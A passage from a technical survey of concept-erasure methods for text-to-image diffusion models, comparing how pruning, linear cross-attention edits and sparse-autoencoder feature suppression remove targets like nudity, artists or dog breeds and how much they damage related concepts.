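If the activations are the values at one position in the picture, the row's output falls by 4.0 for a springer, from 8.8 to 4.8, and by 3.5 for a Clumber spaniel, from 6.8 to 3.3. The neighbour therefore loses nearly as much as the target. The one weight specific to the springer is not zeroed, because it is too small to reach the top two.

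Naming Clumber spaniels in the reference prompts wouldn't fix this. The coat weight's reference score would then be about 3.5, still below its target score of 4.0. The program would still delete it, because it deletes any weight that the target uses even slightly more than the reference does.

An experiment on gender by Chavhan and colleagues may show the same problem. To change the gender of people in pictures of 35 professions, they removed the weights that were more active for prompts such as "a man" than for prompts such as "a woman", or the reverse. This worked in 87 percent of cases on average, but sometimes the person disappeared, even though both sets of prompts describe people. The edit was also stronger than usual, with $k=5$ and marks from 20 steps.

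The losses among painters also fit this explanation. The reference for "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" is just "a cat", so weights for brushstrokes or thick paint look specific to Van Gogh. Everyday objects appear in both prompts of each pair, which may be why they were so well preserved.

### Joining masks for several targets

To erase several objects, Chavhan and colleagues find a mask (a set of marked weights) for each target and delete every weight in any of the masks. Suppose a developer adds golf balls to the targets in the example above. Golf balls usually lie on grass, so the grass neuron's activation may rise to 7 for golf ball prompts. Its weight then scores 4.2, more than the 3.6 on the reference prompts, and the program deletes it. Each mask removes one weight from the row. Erasing golf balls alone would remove 3.0 of the Clumber spaniel's 6.8, but erasing the springer as well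 leaves only 0.3.

Such overlaps become hard to avoid when there are many targets. Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *Forget-It-All* that joining masks in this way "severely degrades generation quality" in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some weights appeared in the masks for most or even all of their targets. These weights evidently help form images in general, so deleting them damages all images.

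To remedy this, they count how many masks contain each weight. The weight stays if the count reaches a set fraction of the number of targets, and otherwise it goes. They also require a weight's average score on the target prompts to exceed its average on the reference prompts by more than one standard deviation, a margin that ConceptPrune lacks. The method removes less than 0.3 percent of the weights.

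Counting how many masks include a weight protects weights that many targets share, but not those that one target shares with a harmless neighbour. If the English springer is the only dog among ten targets, the coat weight appears in just one mask and the program deletes it. If all ten targets are dogs, the program keeps the weights common to dogs, which helps other breeds but may leave the targets easier to draw.

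Sun and colleagues also joined masks, but their method, described below, replaces activations instead of zeroing weights. Going from one erased object to ten lowered the CLIP score only from 30.72 to 30.35 and raised FID from 20.85 to 21.13. However, when they erased several kinds of harmful content together, including violence and self-harm, the model almost stopped drawing people. Nearly all pictures of these harms contain people, while the ten objects have little in common, so the joined masks probably covered much of what the model needs to draw people.

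### How many weights, and which ones

SalUn changes far more weights than ConceptPrune and selects them in another way. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, compute the gradient of the ordinary training loss on pictures of the target, which shows how much a small change in each weight would change that loss. The mask is

$$m = \mathbf{1}\big(\,|\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; D_f)| \ge \gamma\,\big)$$

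where $D_f$ is the set of target pictures and $\gamma$ is a threshold. They set $\gamma$ to the median, so the mask covers half the weights. SalUn then trains these weights to respond to the target's name as the model responds to some other concept, and a retain term applies the ordinary training loss to other pictures.

SalUn's gradient depends on the whole network, whereas ConceptPrune's score uses only one matrix and its input. But SalUn computes the gradient only on pictures of the target, so a weight shared by two breeds also gets a large gradient. The mask therefore doesn't protect the other breed. Only the retain term can do that, and only if it includes pictures of that kind.

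Fan and colleagues tested whether the choice of weights matters by replacing the mask with a random half of the weights. They used a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and erased airplanes. With the random mask, some pictures turned to noise and several other classes looked worse. Both edits changed the same number of weights, so the number can't explain the difference, though the evidence consists of sample pictures.

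On Stable Diffusion, SalUn's FID on the remaining classes, averaged over the same ten objects, was slightly better than ESD's (1.22 against 1.49). Its best result was 0.79, for the English springer, but again the remaining classes included no other dog. A comparison of thirteen methods, covered later, tests SalUn on more closely related concepts. SalUn was also among the most damaging methods in Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests of colours, positions and counts.

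Even a tiny edit can do harm if it changes the wrong parts of the model. In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) first erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD. Then, in each of 22 layers, they switched off the one neuron (here a whole channel of the image grid) whose activity ESD had changed most. FID on COCO captions rose from 14.32 to 17.31. Yang and colleagues suggest that these neurons also served other concepts, since earlier research had found neurons that control general properties such as colour or material.

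In another version, Yang and colleagues used ESD's loss to train a mask that selected individual weights to zero. The mask removed about 0.001 percent of the weights, roughly a hundredth of ConceptPrune's share. FID was 13.60, and nudity was erased on 95 percent of test prompts, compared with 87 percent when they switched off whole neurons. They didn't test concepts close to nudity.

### Replacing activations instead of deleting weights

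ActErase selects its targets much as ConceptPrune does, using Wanda scores and pairs of prompts, but it does not change the weights. During generation, it replaces the selected activations in the feed-forward layers with stored averages from harmless prompts. Sun and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at different values of $\tau$; a larger $\tau$ replaces more activations.

| Setting | Nudity remaining | FID on COCO | CLIP score on COCO |
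|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 17.00 | 31.38 |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 1.9% | 16.65 | 30.42 |
| $\tau = 0.02$ | 0.69% | 36.73 | 28.98 |
| $\tau = 0.03$ | 0.42% | 55.09 | 27.61 |
| No mask (replace everything) | 0% | 84.57 | 25.75 |

The smallest setting already removes nearly all the nudity. Doubling it removes only about one percentage point more and more than doubles FID. FID probably rises because the stored values are the same for every prompt, so each replacement removes some information about the current one. Beyond a certain point, the extra activations have little to do with nudity, and replacing them only damages other pictures.

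The selection rule also mattered when the number of activations was held constant. When Sun and colleagues ranked activations only by how much they differed between the two prompts, 16.6 percent of the nudity remained and FID was 27.27. When they used the Wanda score, 1.9 percent remained and FID was 16.65. The Wanda score thus both erased more nudity and did less damage.

ActErase appears to damage other objects less than ConceptPrune does. For the four targets in the main comparison, the other classes kept 78 to 85 percent of their original accuracy with ActErase and 65 to 73 percent with ConceptPrune. But these four are ActErase's best results among the ten targets in the appendix, where the average is about 70 percent. Erasing the English springer left the other classes with 63.9 percent of their accuracy, and erasing cassette players left 38.5 percent. Sun and colleagues give no ConceptPrune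 figures for the other six targets, so ActErase's lead may be smaller than the main comparison suggests.

### Does better localisation reduce the damage?

If the damage comes from selecting weights poorly, locating the target concept in the network more carefully should help. Li and colleagues developed a method for this called CeFlune, modeled on a brain-imaging procedure that compares a person's brain activity during a task with their activity at rest.

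CeFlune selects whole linear layers, each consisting of a weight matrix and its bias. It runs the model with the target's name and with an empty prompt, using 60 random starting points for each. At each denoising step, it computes a number for every layer that describes how the layer changes the pattern of activations. This gives each layer one curve for the target and one for the empty prompt. If the two curves aren't significantly correlated, CeFlune counts the layer as responsive to the target. For parachutes, it selected six of 264 layers.

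It then trains only those layers. The loss pushes the prediction away from the target, as in ESD, but is designed to preserve the part of the prediction perpendicular to that direction. Another term makes the selected layers respond to the target's name as they originally responded to an empty prompt.

Li and colleagues also counted how many of the model's weights each method involves when it erases parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows these counts alongside each method's scores for the same erasure. The CLIP scores come from only 200 COCO captions, so small differences mean little.

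| Method | Share of weights involved | Parachute missing | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 23.5% | 25.75 |
| ConceptPrune | 0.09% | 93.5% | 25.34 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.66% | 98.5% | 25.59 |
| CeFlune | 1.05% | 100% | 19.58 |
| UCE | 1.80% | 70.5% | 25.91 |
| SalUn | 40.3% | 82.0% | 26.16 |
| ESD | 76.5% | 90.0% | 25.09 |

The share of weights a method involves barely predicts the damage. With parachutes as the target, CeFlune involves about one percent of the weights and does by far the most harm, while SalUn involves 40 percent and has the highest CLIP score. But parachutes are an unusually bad target for CeFlune. Its average score over the other five targets is 25.57, close to the original model's.

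Whether CeFlune or ConceptPrune does less damage to artists similar to Van Gogh depends on the measure. After CeFlune erased Van Gogh, the classifier failed to recognize the requested artist in 22.8 percent of pictures, compared with 39.2 percent for ConceptPrune. But CeFlune's pictures matched their prompts less well, with a CLIP score of 24.93 against 28.44 for ConceptPrune and 31.54 for the original model. A picture may keep enough of Monet's brushwork for the classifier to recognize him but lose much of the scene. Everyday objects also went missing more often with CeFlune than with ConceptPrune (3.0 against 0.9 percent).

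CeFlune differs from ConceptPrune in where it edits and how it edits, so Li and colleagues tested each difference separately. The figures are averages over six targets.

| Layers edited | Edit | Target missing | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same number | Training | 67.1% | 25.09 |
| Located by CeFlune | Training | 96.8% | 24.57 |
| Located by CeFlune | Setting weights to zero | 87.5% | 21.47 |

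Locating the layers made the erasure much stronger but didn't reduce the damage to harmless images. The comparison with random layers isn't quite a fair test of damage, because training the random layers erased less, and training them for longer might have lowered the CLIP score too. The clearest gain in preservation came from training the located layers instead of zeroing them.

Even a perfect search might not find layers that belong to only one concept. When Li and colleagues located 40 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, some pairs from different categories shared up to 71 percent of the layers selected for either concept. They conclude that zeroing such layers could affect several concepts, so they chose training instead. The search is also somewhat unstable. With 20 random starting points instead of 60, the selected layers overlapped with the final set by only 45 percent on average. Sparse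 features, covered in a later section, are a much finer unit than whole layers.

Zeroing did especially badly on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model. Li and colleagues' adaptation of ConceptPrune removed the targets from 97.8 percent of pictures but lowered the CLIP score from 25.37 to 15.16. CeFlune erased almost as much but lowered the score only to 24.83. The adaptation may have needed different settings, since Chavhan and colleagues designed ConceptPrune for the older architecture. But when Sun and colleagues replaced activations in the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 3, the CLIP score fell only from 25.03 to 24.98, so some edits to these layers do little damage.

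## Subtracting a concept's direction from cross-attention

ConceptPrune and similar methods look for weights or layers that are used mainly for one concept. Linear edits instead change weights that concepts share, using direction to separate one concept from another. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each text vector has 768 numbers. An edit can change how the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ transform vectors that point in one direction without affecting vectors at right angles to it. But the vectors of related concepts are rarely at right angles, and much of the damage depends on the angle between them.

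### Unified Concept Editing

UCE, the closed-form method in many of the earlier comparisons, computes the new matrices in one step. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, choose the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i - W_0c_i^*\|_2^2 + \sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j - W_0c_j\|_2^2$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix, $c_i$ is the vector of a target, $c_i^*$ is the vector of its replacement, and the $c_j$ are the concepts to preserve. For an artist's name the replacement might be "art", and for nudity it is an empty prompt. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

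$$W = \Big(\sum_{i} W_0c_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{j} W_0c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i} c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{j} c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The program repeats this for $W_K$ and $W_V$ in every cross-attention layer, which takes less than a minute. UCE can also work on other architectures if their cross-attention has linear matrices, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026).

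With a single target $c$, the formula becomes easier to read. Call the matrix in the second bracket $N$. In their paper on double projections, a later method, Zhang and colleagues show that the output for any vector $p$ then changes by

$$\Delta W\,p = (c^\top N^{-1}p)\;(W_0c^* - W_0c)$$

So the edit pushes every concept in the same direction, away from the target and towards the replacement, by an amount that depends on $c^\top N^{-1}p$.

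TIME, an earlier method that UCE generalises, has no list of preserved concepts and uses $N = cc^\top + \lambda I$. The amount is then

$$\frac{c\cdot p}{\|c\|^2+\lambda}$$

which is zero only if $p$ is at right angles to $c$, much as in the earlier one-matrix example. Adding preserved concepts changes $N$, and with it the amount for each word.

A preserve list doesn't guarantee that the listed concepts stay the same. Zhang and colleagues compare UCE to fitting a line through scattered points, where the best line may miss some of them. They prove that if the overlap $c^\top N^{-1}p$ is at least $\lambda$ times the target's overlap with itself, then $p$ moves at least $\lambda$ times as far as the target does. However, this matters only when the list is crowded or the formula includes an extra penalty. If no vector on the two lists is a combination of the others, which is possible for at most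 768 vectors, some matrix meets every constraint exactly and the preserved concepts don't move. With fewer than 768 vectors, $N$ has no inverse, so programs often add another term to the objective, as *Empty SPACE* does, and preservation becomes approximate again.

UCE seems to reach its limit when it erases many artists. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. With 100 erased, the CLIP score on COCO captions was 30.08, compared with 31.32 for the original model, and FID barely changed. With 500 erased, the CLIP score fell to 21.06 and FID rose from about 15 to 72. They suggest that the model needs to keep some minimum number of artists to generate good images. The 500 vectors may also cover so much of a 768-dimensional space that almost any prompt has a component along some erased artist's vector.

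Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase the ten object classes from the ESD tests one at a time, without a preserve list. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose by 1.6 points, whereas it had fallen sharply with ESD-u. For nudity, UCE changed pictures for ordinary captions about half as much as ESD-u did, but it cut nudity detections by 49 percent, compared with 64 percent for ESD-u.

Zhang and colleagues got a worse result for UCE on the same ten classes, with an average loss of 6.7 points on the other nine. They also found that UCE's code edits only the last token of a name. With "sphere" as the replacement for "golf ball", the edit in effect turns the name into "golf sphere", and a classifier still recognised golf balls in 56 percent of the edited model's pictures. Gandikota and colleagues had reported 0.8 percent, so the choice of replacement probably matters too.

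### What two concepts share

The simplest linear edit removes a direction without replacing it. In a two-dimensional example, the target is $t = (1, 0)$ and a neighbour is $n = (0.8, 0.6)$. Both vectors have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8.

Removing the target's direction sets the first coordinate of every vector to zero. The target becomes the zero vector, and the neighbour becomes $(0, 0.6)$, keeping 36 percent of its squared length.

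To spare the neighbour, split the target into a part along $n$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$t = \underbrace{(0.64,\ 0.48)}_{0.8\,n} + \underbrace{(0.36,\ -0.48)}_{\text{at right angles to } n}$$

Removing only the direction of the second part leaves the neighbour intact, because the neighbour has no component along it. But the target keeps $(0.64, 0.48)$, which points exactly along the neighbour and has 64 percent of the target's original squared length.

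In general, if the cosine between the target and its neighbour is $c$, removing the target's direction also removes a share $c^2$ of the neighbour's squared length. If the edit leaves the neighbour intact instead, the target keeps the same share of its own squared length, because that part is common to both. The share is 25 percent at a cosine of 0.5 and 90 percent at 0.95.

A developer sometimes wants this result. If "English springer" now produces a Clumber spaniel, the erasure has worked. The result is less welcome if the target is nudity, the neighbour is swimwear and the shared part is mostly bare skin.

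What is left depends somewhat on the operation. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) starts from plain removal of the target's direction and finds the closest operation that leaves retained concepts unchanged. In the example, this operation leaves the neighbour intact and turns the target into $(0.64, 0)$, which has only 41 percent of the target's original squared length but still points in the same direction. A later section covers a more general lower bound on the damage.

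### CARE

A method called CARE, published in July 2026, looks for a compromise between removing the whole target direction and sparing the neighbours completely. (It has nothing to do with the CARE score for pictures of people.) Like AdaVD, on which it builds, it leaves the weights alone and edits the value vectors in cross-attention while the model runs. AdaVD removes the direction of the target's value vector $t$. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* replaces this with a direction computed from a few retained concepts, called anchors:

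$$d = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} b_mb_m^\top + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_M$ are the anchors' value vectors, usually six of them, and $\gamma$ is the shrinkage parameter. The inverse shrinks those parts of $t$ that lie in directions the anchors use heavily. The program then changes each value vector $v$ to

$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

where $\delta$ is a gate that opens when $v$ is similar to the target.

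If $\gamma$ is very large, the anchors hardly matter and $d$ points along $t$, as in AdaVD. If $\gamma$ is close to zero, $d$ points along the part of $t$ at right angles to all the anchors. Applied to the two vectors above, with $n$ as the only anchor and the gate fully open, the formula gives:

| Shrinkage $\gamma$ | Target's squared length left | Neighbour's squared length left |
|---|---|---|
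| Very large | 0% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 95% |
| Close to zero | 64% | 100% |

Middle values of $\gamma$ give a fairly good trade-off. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the neighbour keeps more than twice as much as under full removal, and the target still loses three quarters of its squared length. These values of $\gamma$ aren't comparable with those used in the real model, because the vectors there have different lengths.

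CARE also has a minimum-disturbance result. For a fixed direction $d$ and a fixed gate between 0 and 1, $v'$ is the closest vector to $v$ whose component along $d$ is $1-\delta$ times that of $v$. This is because all vectors with the required component lie on a flat surface at right angles to $d$, and the shortest path to that surface runs along $d$. The same holds for AdaVD with $t$ in place of $d$, so the result doesn't show which direction is better. It also applies to only one value vector at a time and doesn't limit how much the finished image changes.

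The evidence for the direction itself comes from experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows a small test targeting two celebrities, where lower is better in every column. In the main experiments, the unedited model scored 30.77 for Bruce Lee and 29.80 for Melania Trump.

| $\gamma$ | Bruce Lee, CLIP score | Melania Trump, CLIP score | Tom Cruise, FID (Lee erased) | Anne Hathaway, FID (Trump erased) |
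|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29.99 | 29.46 | 4.09 | 4.21 |
| 0.10 | 30.01 | 29.39 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| 0.20 | 17.19 | 21.59 | 6.53 | 5.09 |
| 0.50 | 17.27 | 21.17 | 7.56 | 5.64 |
| 1.00 | 17.65 | 20.99 | 10.06 | 5.33 |
| AdaVD | 18.95 | 22.33 | 11.72 | 6.93 |

At $\gamma = 0.2$, CARE erases both people more thoroughly than AdaVD and changes the other two less. Between 0.10 and 0.20, the method goes from erasing almost nothing to erasing about as much as it ever does, so in this test $\gamma$ works more like a switch than the continuous dial the paper describes.

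CARE also erases more than AdaVD, which is odd. In the two-vector example, removing $t$ itself leaves nothing of the target, so removing any other direction should erase less. Perhaps what CARE leaves behind resembles the anchors, so the model draws some other person instead of a vague likeness of Bruce Lee.

The results for cartoon characters are harder to interpret. When CARE erased Snoopy, Snoopy's CLIP score fell from 28.51 to 19.42, slightly below AdaVD's 20.28. Pictures of SpongeBob seemed to change little, with an FID of 7.42 compared with 8.56 for AdaVD. But in the supplement, SpongeBob's CLIP score falls from 27.30 to 22.74 under CARE and only to 27.25 under AdaVD. Pictures that hardly changed should still match their prompts about as well as before. Some of these figures may be wrong, because SpongeBob's score was 27.24 when CARE erased Mickey Mouse along with Snoopy. If they are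 correct, CARE damaged the pictures of SpongeBob in a way that FID did not detect.

### Correcting the direction by the amount of overlap

RASteer applies a similar correction to the activations that cross-attention layers output. It finds a concept's direction by running pairs of prompts with and without the concept and averaging the differences between their activations. CASteer, the method it improves on, subtracts the target concept's direction from any activation that points that way, but other concepts' activations often do too. In one test, *RASteer* found that CASteer's usual threshold triggered on 65 percent of the activations of retained concepts and missed 21 percent of the target's.

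RASteer measures the overlap $o$, the share of the target direction's squared length that lies among the retained concepts' directions. It takes only a fraction $1-o$ of the shared part out of the target direction. It takes out less when the overlap is larger, because taking out all of the shared part would leave too little of the target to remove. In the two-vector example, $o$ is 0.64, so RASteer takes out 36 percent of the shared part. Removing the resulting direction leaves 5 percent of the target's squared length and 58 percent of the neighbour's. By default on Stable Diffusion 1.4, RASteer subtracts twice the component along this direction, which reverses the component instead of removing it.

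After RASteer erased Snoopy, CLIP recognised Snoopy in 10.8 percent of pictures and Mickey Mouse in 99.6 percent. With CASteer the figures were 35.0 and 94.6 percent, so the correction helped both to erase Snoopy and to preserve Mickey Mouse. Artists are more difficult. When RASteer erased Rembrandt, CLIP still recognised 98.8 percent of the Van Gogh pictures, but their FID relative to the original model's pictures was 184, compared with 54 for UCE. However, UCE left far more of Rembrandt's style, which CLIP recognised in 37.1 percent of pictures, against 2.9 percent for RASteer.

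### Rewriting the weights around protected concepts

An edit to the weights can avoid the trade-off between the target and one neighbour, because it can send the target's vector to a different output instead of just subtracting from it. The double-projection method does this. Let $r$ be the part of the target $c$ at right angles to every preserved vector. The change to the matrix is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W_0(c^*-c)\,r^\top}{\|r\|^2}$$

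For a preserved vector, $r^\top p = 0$, so its output doesn't change, whereas UCE only penalizes such changes. For the target, $r^\top c = \|r\|^2$, so its output becomes exactly the replacement's output.

Protecting the concepts on the list can increase the damage to concepts that aren't on it. In the two-vector example, $r$ is $(0.36, -0.48)$. A third concept, $m = (0.8, -0.6)$, is as similar to the target as $n$ is but lies on its other side. With nothing on the list, the smallest edit that redirects the target shifts $m$ by 0.8 times the target's shift. With $n$ on the list, the smallest edit shifts $m$ by 1.6 times the target's shift, so protecting $n$ doubles the damage to $m$.

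Protecting one neighbour whose cosine similarity to the target is $c$ multiplies the size of the edit by $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. This factor is 1.7 at a cosine of 0.8 and about 5 at 0.98, the similarity that Thakral and colleagues measured between pictures of Welsh springers and Brittany spaniels. Text vectors for the two breeds may be more or less similar than the pictures. The method offsets some of this growth by choosing a replacement close to the target.

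On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhang and colleagues used the method to erase the ten object classes one at a time. The classifier still recognised the target in 0.8 percent of pictures, and accuracy on the other nine classes fell by 2.4 points, compared with 6.7 for UCE. For ConceptPrune it fell by 32.5 points, much closer to what Sun and colleagues found than to ConceptPrune's own figures. The test favours double projections somewhat, because the nine classes were apparently also the protected ones and none are closely related to each other.

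Zhang and colleagues explain that the protected classes still lost accuracy because the vectors in a real prompt differ from the ones on the list. The text encoder mixes each word with the words before it and with its position, so "church" in "an image of a church" has a slightly different vector from "church" alone. On FLUX, they edited the embedding layers, before this mixing happens, and the loss in accuracy was only 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 for UCE.

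*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* argues that adding anything to the weights is the wrong kind of change. In a small experiment, halving all the numbers in the key and value matrices hardly affected a picture of a cat. Rotating all the columns of a matrix together changed what the picture showed, and rotating each column separately ruined it. The method therefore multiplies $W$ by an orthogonal matrix $P$, which can rotate or reflect vectors but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. In its basic version, $P$ minimises

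$$\|PWC_1 - WC_*\|_F^2 + \|PWC_0 - WC_0\|_F^2$$

where the columns of $C_1$, $C_*$ and $C_0$ are the targets, their replacements and the retained concepts. This is a standard problem with an exact solution. Put $WC_1$ and $WC_0$ side by side as $A$, and $WC_*$ and $WC_0$ as $B$. If the singular value decomposition of $BA^\top$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, then $P = UV^\top$.

Preserving angles has a drawback. If the neighbour's output doesn't change, the target's output must keep the same angle to it, so the target can't become less similar to the neighbour. As with subtraction, the target and the neighbour keep what they share.

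The method nevertheless works well with many targets. After it erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector still recognised 94.4 percent of the pictures of other celebrities, compared with 76.8 percent for UCE. The method also erased far more of the targets than UCE did. SPEED reached 92.7 percent without rotating the weights, by adding to them only in directions that the preserved concepts don't use, so most of the improvement over UCE doesn't depend on rotation.

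### Retain sets that are too short or too long

The exact guarantees above cover only the listed vectors and their combinations. If a neighbouring concept is missing from the list, only the part of its vector that the listed concepts can express is protected. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure* partly tests this. Its retain set normally includes the words of 30,000 COCO captions as well as concepts close to the targets. Without the captions, the detector recognised other celebrities about as often as before (94.3 percent), but ordinary images got worse, with FID on COCO captions rising from 18.3 to 22.8.

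Protecting a broad list of concepts doesn't prevent all damage to harmless images. In *HOSE*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) protected general knowledge in Stable Diffusion 1.4 while erasing single objects. After they erased the tench, detection rates for churches and cassette players each fell by 11 percentage points. Each drop probably represents four pictures out of 36, so it could be partly chance. The researchers suggest that the edit also suppressed visual features that the fish shares with other things, such as repetitive textures.

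At the other extreme, the target's vector can be a linear combination of the preserved vectors. Then $r$ is zero, and the double-projection method can't change the target at all. This can happen even if the preserved concepts are unrelated to the target, because any 768 vectors span the whole space as long as none is a linear combination of the others. A retain set of 1,000 harmless object names could therefore make it impossible to preserve them all exactly and still erase the target.

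Even a short list of closely related anchors can weaken erasure. When CARE erased Bruce Lee with such anchors, his CLIP score was 22.88, compared with 17.19 for the usual anchors, where a higher score means weaker erasure. Pictures of Tom Cruise also changed more (an FID of 9.98 against 6.53), so the weaker erasure didn't improve preservation. RASteer reports the same loss of erasure when the entire shared part is taken out of the direction, with Snoopy still recognisable in a sample picture.

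With a long list, the usual solution is to protect only the directions that the preserved concepts use most. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the method protects the $k$ strongest directions, the output for a listed concept changes by at most

$$\|Z^*\|_2\;\sigma_{k+1}$$

where $Z^*$ measures the size of the edit and $\sigma_{k+1}$ is the strength of the strongest unprotected direction. Protecting fewer directions leaves more room to erase the target but weakens this guarantee.

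HOSE sets the cutoff separately for different parts of the network. It computes how strongly a sample of COCO captions uses each direction of the text vectors and allows edits only along directions whose use falls below the cutoff. The cutoff is strict in shallow layers, which Wei and colleagues associate with textures and edges, and looser in deep layers, which they associate with specific concepts. They compared this with using a single cutoff for all layers when erasing nudity and violence together.

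| Setting | NudeNet detections | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 560 | 32.57 |
| UCE | 159 | 38.60 |
| Strict threshold in all layers | 178 | 31.26 |
| HOSE, three thresholds | 116 | 34.87 |
| Loose threshold in all layers | 54 | 40.28 |

HOSE does better than UCE on both measures. However, most of its difference from either single threshold is a trade-off between detections and FID. Linear interpolation between the two thresholds gives an FID of about 35.8 at 116 detections, so varying the threshold by layer improves FID by roughly one point.

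## Suppressing sparse features instead of neurons

A linear edit works best if its direction represents the target and little else. But the text vector for "naked" also carries information about people, skin and photographs. Since 2025, several groups have trained a second network to break such vectors into smaller parts, so they can remove only the parts that respond to the target.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

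A layer with 768 neurons can have at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent far more than 768 concepts if their directions overlap a little. This arrangement, called superposition, works because any one prompt contains very few of the concepts, so overlapping ones rarely interfere.

It also means that a single neuron takes part in many concepts. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) say in *Concept Acupuncturist* that this is why methods that switch off neurons, such as ConceptPrune, struggle to remove one concept without disturbing others.

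The smallest example has two neurons and three concepts, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1,\ 0),\qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.87),\qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Setting the first neuron to zero removes $a$ completely, but it also removes a quarter of the squared length of both $b$ and $c$. Neither neuron represents only one concept, because the first is used for all three and the second for $b$ and $c$.

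A sparse autoencoder describes an activation by its directions instead of its neurons. It has an encoder, which turns the activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$ (the features), and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(h-b_{pre})+b_{enc}\big),\qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the error $\|\hat h-h\|^2$, usually with a small extra term that encourages the use of inactive features. Since only $K$ features can be active at once, each one tends to represent a pattern that recurs across many inputs. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$, written $w_i$ below, is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the activation.

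Suppose the encoder in the example takes the dot product of the activation with each of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and sets negative results to zero. For the activation $a$, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the features are $(1, 0, 0)$ and only the correct one is active. If a prompt contains both $a$ and $b$, the activation is $(0.5,\ 0.87)$ and the features are $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The correct two features are active, but each is half as strong as it would be alone because the directions $a$ and $b$ partly cancel. The features therefore separate the concepts even though the concepts' directions still overlap.

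### SNCE

*A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse features to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The "neuron" in the name of its method, SNCE, is a sparse feature. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the ninth block of the text encoder to turn each token's 768 numbers into 3,072 features, of which 32 are active at a time. Most of the 30,000 training prompts were unsafe, and some came from I2P, which is also the test set.

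1. A language model writes 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman".
2. The program scores every feature on both sets of prompts:
$$s_i = f_i\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_{ij}$$
Here $N$ is the number of token positions, $z_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $j$ (after scaling), and $f_i$ is the number of positions where the feature is active. A high score therefore requires a feature to be both frequent and strong.
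3. It discards every feature that is active for any of the harmless prompts and ranks the rest by their score on the target prompts.
4. It subtracts the top features from the text embedding of the user's prompt:
$$\tilde h = h-\lambda\sum_{i\in R} z_i^{list}\,w_i$$
where $R$ is the set of chosen features and $\lambda$ is the strength, 0.8 for nudity.

The third step is stricter than ConceptPrune's comparison of scores, but it can miss the same problem. The harmless prompts describe people without mentioning nudity, and if none of them mentions swimwear, a feature for bare skin in general would pass the test.

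In the last step, the activations $z^{list}$ come from a fixed list of words such as "naked" and "topless", not from the user's prompt. As published, the formula subtracts the same vector from every prompt, including one for a bowl of fruit.

| Features suppressed | NudeNet detections | CLIP score on COCO | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| 1 | 25 | 30.97 | 15.85 |
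| 10 | 23 | 30.89 | 16.53 |
| 20 | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |

Suppressing one feature removes 621 of the 646 detections and lowers the CLIP score by 0.37. Suppressing the next nineteen removes only eight more and lowers the score by another 0.10. In the same tests, Concept Ablation and SPM kept slightly higher CLIP scores (31.21 and 31.01) but left 95 and 56 detections, respectively.

These preservation figures may not hold at other strengths. With ten or twenty features, He and colleagues saw noticeable changes to the rest of the picture once $\lambda$ exceeded 1.0. They used 1.2 for violence, and the share of pictures flagged as violent fell only from 40.1 to 17.7 percent, slightly worse than ESD's 16.7 percent.

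Suppressing one feature isn't always enough to remove a concept, either. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, Xiahou and colleagues removed nudity by suppressing a single feature, but the model still generated churches when they suppressed any one of the five strongest church features. They suggest that a church consists of several visual parts, such as spires and walls, each with its own features.

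### OrthoEraser

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *OrthoEraser* that suppressing the right features still damages harmless images, because the directions of sparse features overlap. Their method looks for the harmless features that an edit would disturb, then adjusts the edit to avoid them.

1. The program chooses a layer by measuring how strongly words like "naked" influence the nouns they describe. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 this is layer 10, apparently of the text encoder.
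2. It picks the sensitive features $S$ with SNCE's score, ranking them by the difference between the target prompts and the harmless ones.
3. It deletes these features from the activation and encodes the result again:
$$h' = h-\sum_{i\in S}z_iw_i,\qquad z' = \text{Enc}(h'),\qquad \delta_j=\mathbb{E}\,|z_j-z'_j|$$
The harmless features with the largest average shift $\delta_j$ are the coupled features.
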